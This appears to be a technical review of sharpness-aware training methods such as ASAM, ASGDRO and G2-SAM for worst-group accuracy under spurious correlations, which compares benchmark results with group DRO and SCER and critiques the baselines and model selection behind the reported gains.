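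| Dataset | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | ASAM, average | ASAM, worst group | ERM tuned by Liu and colleagues, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 63.7% | 97.4% | 72.4% | 72.6% |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 47.8% | 93.7% | 46.5% | 47.2% |
| CivilComments | 92.2% | 56.0% | 92.3% | 58.9% | 57.4% |
| MultiNLI | 82.4% | 67.9% | 82.2% | 68.6% | 67.9% |

ASAM seems to gain 8.7 points over ERM on Waterbirds, but the researchers tuned ASAM themselves and copied the ERM row from earlier papers. Compared with the tuned ERM networks in the last column, ASAM is 0.2 points behind on Waterbirds, 0.7 behind on CelebA, 1.5 ahead on CivilComments and 0.7 ahead on MultiNLI. Because this comparison is across papers, it can't rule out a small effect in either direction, but it does show that tuned ERM can do about as well as ASAM on Waterbirds.

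ASAM's reported worst-group accuracy changed between the two versions of the paper, rising from 43.3% to 46.5% on CelebA and falling from 61.6% to 58.9% on CivilComments. Both changes are about as large as ASAM's supposed effects on these datasets.

No paper appears to report worst-group accuracy for ordinary SAM on CivilComments or MultiNLI. Springer and colleagues trained models with SAM on Waterbirds and CelebA, but they report average test errors, weighting each group by its share of the training set. If the error on waterbirds on land fell by ten points, this average would fall by only about 0.1 points.

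### Why one core feature may not be enough

Flatness alone does little for worst-group accuracy, so several researchers have combined it with group labels. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* proposes the most developed of these methods, ASGDRO (adaptive sharpness-aware group DRO).

Its starting point is that a classifier can ignore the background and still be fragile. A network might recognise waterbirds by their feet alone. This works for every group in the training set, so group DRO does not push the network to learn other features. The network then fails when the feet are under water, whereas one that also uses the beak and tail can still classify the bird. The researchers call learning enough core features "sufficient invariant learning" and argue that minima that are flat for every group lead to it.

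The paper proves that, for a simple linear model, the flattest solution uses all the core features equally. As in the earlier two-feature example, this is because adaptive sharpness grows with the sum of the features' squared contributions to the output. With three features, this sum is 1 if one feature produces the whole output and $\tfrac13$ if each contributes a third.

The theorem assumes that every feature is a core feature. If one of the three were the background, adaptive sharpness alone would still give it a third of the output. The output for a waterbird on land would then be $\tfrac13+\tfrac13-\tfrac13=\tfrac13$ instead of 1. Group DRO would have to prevent this by using that group's high loss to push the background's contribution down, which only works until the network memorises its training examples from the group.

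The argument for using a perturbation is less convincing. The researchers assume that the loss stays low along the straight line between a model that uses all core features and one that uses a single core feature, and conclude that it should be low throughout a radius large enough to reach the single-feature models. But the radii they list reach only 0.8, and setting a whole filter to zero takes a relative change of 1, so the perturbation is probably too small to remove a feature from a real network. A flat region could also exist around a model that uses only one feature.

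### The ASGDRO algorithm

ASGDRO minimises the highest group loss at perturbed weights:

$$\min_w \; \max_g \; L_g(w+\hat\delta)$$

As in group DRO, the algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, and the weights add up to 1. In the version used for the benchmarks, each training step does the following:

1. Compute ASAM's perturbation $\hat\delta$ from the gradient of the average loss.
2. Measure each group's loss at the perturbed weights $w+\hat\delta$.
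3. Multiply each $q_g$ by $e^{\gamma L_g(w+\hat\delta)}$ and rescale them so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Compute the gradient of $\sum_g q_g L_g$ at the perturbed weights and apply it to the original weights $w$.

The constant $\gamma$ is 0.01, so the group weights change slowly. If two groups start with equal weights and have perturbed losses of 2.0 and 0.2, the first group's weight is 1.8% larger than the second's after one step. After 100 such steps, it is about six times as large.

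In the theory, each group has its own perturbation, but apart from a toy example, all the experiments use the same perturbation for every group, which saves computation. According to the earlier version, separate perturbations would also make sharpness hard to compare across groups, because their losses can differ greatly.

Sharing one perturbation across groups weakens the link between ASGDRO and flatness in every group. Suppose the model is at a minimum of the loss for waterbirds on land, and the shared perturbation has length 0.1 and points in a direction where that loss has a curvature of 1. The perturbation raises the loss by 0.005. A perturbation of the same length in a direction with a curvature of 50 would raise it by 0.25, but ASGDRO doesn't test that direction.

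### A test with two core features

Heterogeneous-CMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images in two classes, tests whether a network learns a second core feature. Each class has its own digit shapes and its own colour, so either feature predicts the label perfectly. The spurious feature is a small box. In training, 95% of the images with a box at the top left belong to one class and 95% of those with a box at the bottom right belong to the other. The test set reverses this link. Some test images also lack the colour or the box.

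| Method | Colour, shape and misleading box | Colour and shape | Shape and misleading box | Shape only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.11% | 98.75% | 34.64% | 57.41% |
| ASAM | 98.57% | 98.12% | 34.78% | 57.07% |
| Group DRO | 99.95% | 99.92% | 57.53% | 61.44% |
| ASGDRO | 99.88% | 99.83% | 66.62% | 69.17% |

All four methods learned the colour. With the colour removed, ASGDRO did best, although its two results vary by about six points between runs. Even its 69% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, perhaps partly because the networks had never seen digits without their usual colour.

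ASAM's results are almost the same as ERM's. This is hard to explain if flatness by itself makes a network use more core features, since the theorem doesn't need more than one group and should also apply to ASAM. The results also don't support the view that sharpness-aware training balances features, at least in the final prediction. ASAM might still have encoded the shape better than ERM did without using it to predict.

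Group DRO is a fairer comparison for ASGDRO than ASAM is. According to the earlier version, ASGDRO and group DRO were both trained on data resampled to account for the groups, whereas ERM and ASAM were not. ASGDRO's 7.7-point lead over group DRO on shape alone is therefore the best evidence that a flatness term can help when group labels are already used.

### What flatness adds to group DRO

The table below makes the same two comparisons on the benchmarks. The first column gives ASAM's worst-group accuracy minus ERM's, and the second gives ASGDRO's minus group DRO's, both in percentage points. In the coloured MNIST used here, 25% of the images have wrong labels. The MultiNLI figures again come from the earlier version, and the Heterogeneous-CMNIST figures use accuracy on shape alone.

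| Dataset | ASAM minus ERM | ASGDRO minus group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | +8.7 | +0.8 |
| CelebA | −1.3 | +3.8 |
| CivilComments | +2.9 | +1.8 |
| MultiNLI | +0.7 | +1.3 |
| Coloured MNIST | +34.1 | +5.6 |
| Heterogeneous-CMNIST | −0.3 | +7.7 |

ASGDRO has higher worst-group accuracy than group DRO on all six datasets, while adding ASAM to ERM sometimes raises it and sometimes lowers it. If this pattern is real, flatness helps mainly when something else already keeps the network from relying on the spurious feature.

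However, apart from Heterogeneous-CMNIST, the ERM and group DRO figures come from earlier papers. The 34-point gain on coloured MNIST, for example, is relative to an ERM result of 0.0%. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports 30.9% for ERM on what seems to be a very similar dataset, which would reduce ASAM's gain to about three points.

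ASGDRO's gains over group DRO shrink in the same way. ASGDRO reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 91.0% on CelebA. Liu and colleagues also got 91.4% on Waterbirds with plain group DRO, and Izmailov and colleagues got 90.6% on CelebA with group DRO stopped at its best validation result. CelebA's worst group has only 180 test images, so the 0.4-point difference is less than one image.

The experiments also included WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in practice. On Camelyon17, which tests on tissue images from a hospital absent in training, ASGDRO reached 81.0%, compared with 68.4% for group DRO and 70.3% for ERM. On RxRx1, which contains microscope images of cells, ASGDRO reached 32.2%, group DRO 23.0% and ERM 29.9%. ASGDRO's gains over group DRO are large, but there is no ASAM result for comparison. Since group DRO did worse than ERM on both datasets, ASAM alone might have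 done as well as ASGDRO or better.

There is a similar gap on DomainBed, where ASGDRO averaged 65.9% and group DRO 60.7%. But GSAM, a refinement of SAM that uses no group labels, reached 65.1%, so most of ASGDRO's advantage there may come from sharpness-aware training in general. An existing method for adapting CLIP averaged 72.6% on its own, 72.9% with group DRO and 74.0% with ASGDRO.

### Curvature in the rare groups

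A further test is whether ASGDRO finds minima that are flat for every group. On CelebA, *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* reports that the Hessian's eigenvalues were lower in every group with ASGDRO than with group DRO. Group DRO's minima were especially sharp for the two blond groups, which include the rare blond men, while ASGDRO's eigenvalues were more even. The earlier version gives the largest eigenvalues on Waterbirds:

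| Method | Common groups | Rare groups | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 990 | 4,894 | 2,265 |
| ASAM | 972 | 5,475 | 2,624 |
| Group DRO | 131 | 447 | 353 |
| ASGDRO | 107 | 342 | 279 |

Under ERM, the loss was about five times as sharp for the rare groups as for the common ones. ASAM left sharpness almost unchanged for the common groups and increased it by 12% for the rare ones. This agrees with the argument that a small group's curvature hardly affects the average.

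Group DRO, which has no flatness term, reduced the rare groups' largest eigenvalue by 91%, and ASGDRO then reduced it by another 23%. Most of the flattening therefore came from training on the worst group's loss. Flatter minima also didn't always have higher worst-group accuracy, since ASAM scored higher than ERM on Waterbirds despite its sharper minimum.

These figures need some caution because they are ordinary eigenvalues, which change with the scale of the weights, and the networks may have had different weight decay. They also don't fit the training set's group shares. The largest eigenvalue of an average can't exceed the average of the largest eigenvalues, which for ERM is $0.95\times990+0.05\times4{,}894\approx1{,}185$, but the reported value is 2,265. The curvature estimates may come from data with different group shares, or they may be noisy.

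### G2-SAM and its group-specific perturbation

Ji and colleagues propose a method that does perturb the weights separately for each group it considers. Group-gap Guided SAM (G2-SAM) picks the groups with the highest losses, by default the top quarter, and minimises the average over them of

$$L_g(w) + \lambda\big(L_g(w+\hat\delta_g) - L_g(w)\big)$$

Here $\hat\delta_g$ is SAM's perturbation for group $g$, so the second term is $\lambda$ times that group's sharpness. Waterbirds and CelebA each have four groups, so the top quarter is just the worst group. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the setting in all the main experiments, the objective is

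$$0.9\,L_g(w) + 0.1\,L_g(w+\hat\delta_g)$$

On these datasets, G2-SAM therefore roughly minimises the worst group's loss plus a weak sharpness penalty. Ji and colleagues say that it reduces differences in sharpness between groups, but the formula penalises only the sharpness of the selected groups.

In the results table of its paper, G2-SAM reached 91.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 89.7% on CelebA. The text gives 92.9% and 90.2%, and a lead of more than three points over group DRO on CelebA, but the lead in the table is 0.8 points. The table's group DRO results have no standard deviations, and their worst-group figures exactly match those of Liu and colleagues, so they are probably copied.

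The comparison with SAM is also unequal. On these two datasets, G2-SAM includes a final round of training for the last layer, but SAM, ASAM and GSAM do not. When Ji and colleagues retrained the last layer of other networks on Waterbirds, they got these results:

| Method | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, last layer retrained | 89.5% | 92.6% |
| Group DRO, last layer retrained | 89.9% | 90.2% |
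| SAM, last layer retrained | 92.8% | 93.5% |
| G2-SAM | 91.9% | 94.1% |

SAM with last-layer retraining had higher worst-group accuracy than G2-SAM. Retraining added 14.3 points to SAM's result, so it probably also explains most of G2-SAM's lead over the other sharpness-aware methods on Waterbirds.

This table is also the closest to a direct test of whether SAM improves the features of a strong network. Ji and colleagues used a larger network than Springer and colleagues, and images of 224 by 224 pixels instead of 96 by 96, and SAM still led ERM by 3.3 points after the last layer was retrained. That fits the claim that SAM's features are better than the original classifier's accuracy suggests. But the table gives no standard deviations, and elsewhere in the paper ERM with a retrained last layer varied by 2.6 points between runs, so a second experiment could easily produce a different result.

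Without last-layer training, G2-SAM had almost the same worst-group accuracy on two face datasets as GSAM, which uses no group labels. The task is to recognise gender, and the groups also differ by age in UTKFace and by race in FairFace. G2-SAM got 78.1% on UTKFace and 93.6% on FairFace, while GSAM got 78.0% and 93.5%.

G2-SAM's results are stronger on coloured MNIST. When colour matched the label in 99% of the training images, its worst-group accuracy was 86.4%, eight points above group DRO. Removing the sharpness term lowered worst-group accuracy by 5.2 points on coloured MNIST and by 3.0 on FairFace. These ablations suggest that the term helps, but on FairFace the version without it scored 90.6%, below ERM's 93.0%. The term may therefore mostly offset accuracy lost there by training only on the worst groups.

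### FairSAM and corrupted images

*FairSAM* (2025) adapts SAM to the related problem of keeping image corruption, such as added noise, from harming one demographic group more than another. It trains on clean images and tests on corrupted ones, and uses a sensitive attribute to divide the people in the data into an advantaged and a disadvantaged group.

The images themselves change here, unlike in a subpopulation shift, and the attribute need not predict the label. A method could make two demographic groups equally robust to noise without reducing a network's reliance on a spurious feature. The groups also don't depend on the label, so a good result for men overall could hide poor accuracy on blond men, who are a small share of the men in CelebA.

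### Comparison with methods that ignore flatness

If worst-group accuracy depended mainly on finding flat minima in every group, methods that optimise for them should beat methods that don't. One way to test this is to compare them with SCER (Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization), which has no flatness term and acts directly on the network's features and final layer. Park and colleagues, two of whom also worked on ASGDRO, developed SCER.

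SCER averages the feature vectors of each group. The difference between the averages for waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land gives a spurious direction, because only the background changes. The difference between the averages for waterbirds and landbirds on the same background gives a core direction. SCER then adds two terms to the worst-group loss, one that penalises final-layer weights that point along the spurious direction and one that rewards weights that point along the core direction.

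In the earlier two-number example, the classifier used $b + 3s$, where $b$ stood for the bird and $s$ for the background. With ordinary lengths, the cosine between its weights $(1, 3)$ and the spurious direction is 0.95, and the cosine with the core direction is 0.32. Reducing the weight on $s$ to 0.5 changes these to 0.45 and 0.89. (SCER measures lengths in a way that takes the spread of the features into account, but the idea is the same.)

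The table compares worst-group accuracies. A dash means that the paper gives no result.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, as listed with ASGDRO | 90.6% | 87.2% | 70.0% | 77.7% |
| Group DRO, as listed with SCER | 78.6% | 89.0% | 70.6% | 76.0% |
| ASGDRO | 91.4% | 91.0% | 71.8% | 79.0% |
| G2-SAM | 91.9% | 89.7% | – | – |
| SCER | 91.2% | 91.4% | 74.0% | 76.8% |

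The three new methods are within about two points of each other on Waterbirds and CelebA. SCER leads on CivilComments and ASGDRO on MultiNLI. All three use group labels in training, and the flatness-based methods show no clear advantage.

The two group DRO rows differ by 12 points on Waterbirds, far more than the new methods differ from each other. SCER therefore beats group DRO by either 12.6 points or 0.6, depending on which row is the baseline. LaBonte and colleagues point out that CivilComments also comes in two versions, with 4 and 16 groups. The worst of 16 groups will usually score lower than the worst of 4.

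### How model selection can produce a gain

In the ASGDRO experiments, the researchers chose the hyperparameters and when to stop training by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Their search for Waterbirds covered two batch sizes, three learning rates, three strengths of weight decay and four radii. A full search would cover 72 combinations for ASAM and 288 for ASGDRO, which has one further setting with four values. ERM and group DRO have no radius, so the same grid would give each of them 18 combinations.

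Trying several radii and keeping the best result can raise the reported accuracy even if the radius has no effect. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA had a standard deviation of 3.1 points between the ERM runs of Ji and colleagues. With that much variation, if a researcher trains one network for each of four radii, the best will on average be about 3.2 points above the mean. If the researcher instead averages three runs for each radius and picks the best average, the gain is about 1.8 points. In practice, the gain would be somewhat smaller, because validation accuracy ranks the networks imperfectly. It would disappear if the researcher trained new networks with the chosen radius and reported only those.

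The length of training can matter even more. LaBonte and colleagues found the collapse in worst-group accuracy in long runs, with about three times the usual number of steps on CelebA. It also occurred when they weighted the rarer class more heavily in the loss instead of sampling it more often. They attribute the collapse to overfitting on the rare group within the rarer class, and note that well-tuned early stopping seems to prevent most of it.

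Early stopping could easily make SAM look better than it is, because SAM can learn more slowly than ERM. Suppose that ERM's worst-group accuracy peaks at 70% after 10 epochs and falls to 50% after 50, and that SAM follows the same curve at half the speed. After 50 epochs, SAM is ahead only because it has overfitted less so far. Both methods score 70% if the researcher stops each at its own peak, but SAM appears to gain 20 points if the researcher stops only SAM at its peak and trains ERM for all 50 epochs.

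Even the method of balancing classes can change the baseline. LaBonte and colleagues found that discarding images until the classes were equal in size raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA but lowered it on Waterbirds. Waterbirds has 3.31 times as many landbirds as waterbirds, so balancing cuts the 184 landbirds on water to about 56. CelebA's only very small group, blond men, is in the rarer class, so it loses no images.

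Selecting by worst-group accuracy also requires group labels in the validation set. SAM and ASAM use no group labels in training, so needing them for validation removes part of their appeal. The effect of this selection on SAM and ASAM is unknown, but for Just Train Twice it made a difference of 24 points on Waterbirds. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists whether each method it compares uses group labels from the training data, the validation data or both.

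A fair test of SAM or ASAM would give ERM the same number of tuning attempts, stop all methods by the same rule, and report new runs at the chosen settings. It would also report results for settings chosen by average validation accuracy, the only option for someone without group labels. No published comparison on the four benchmarks appears to do all of this.
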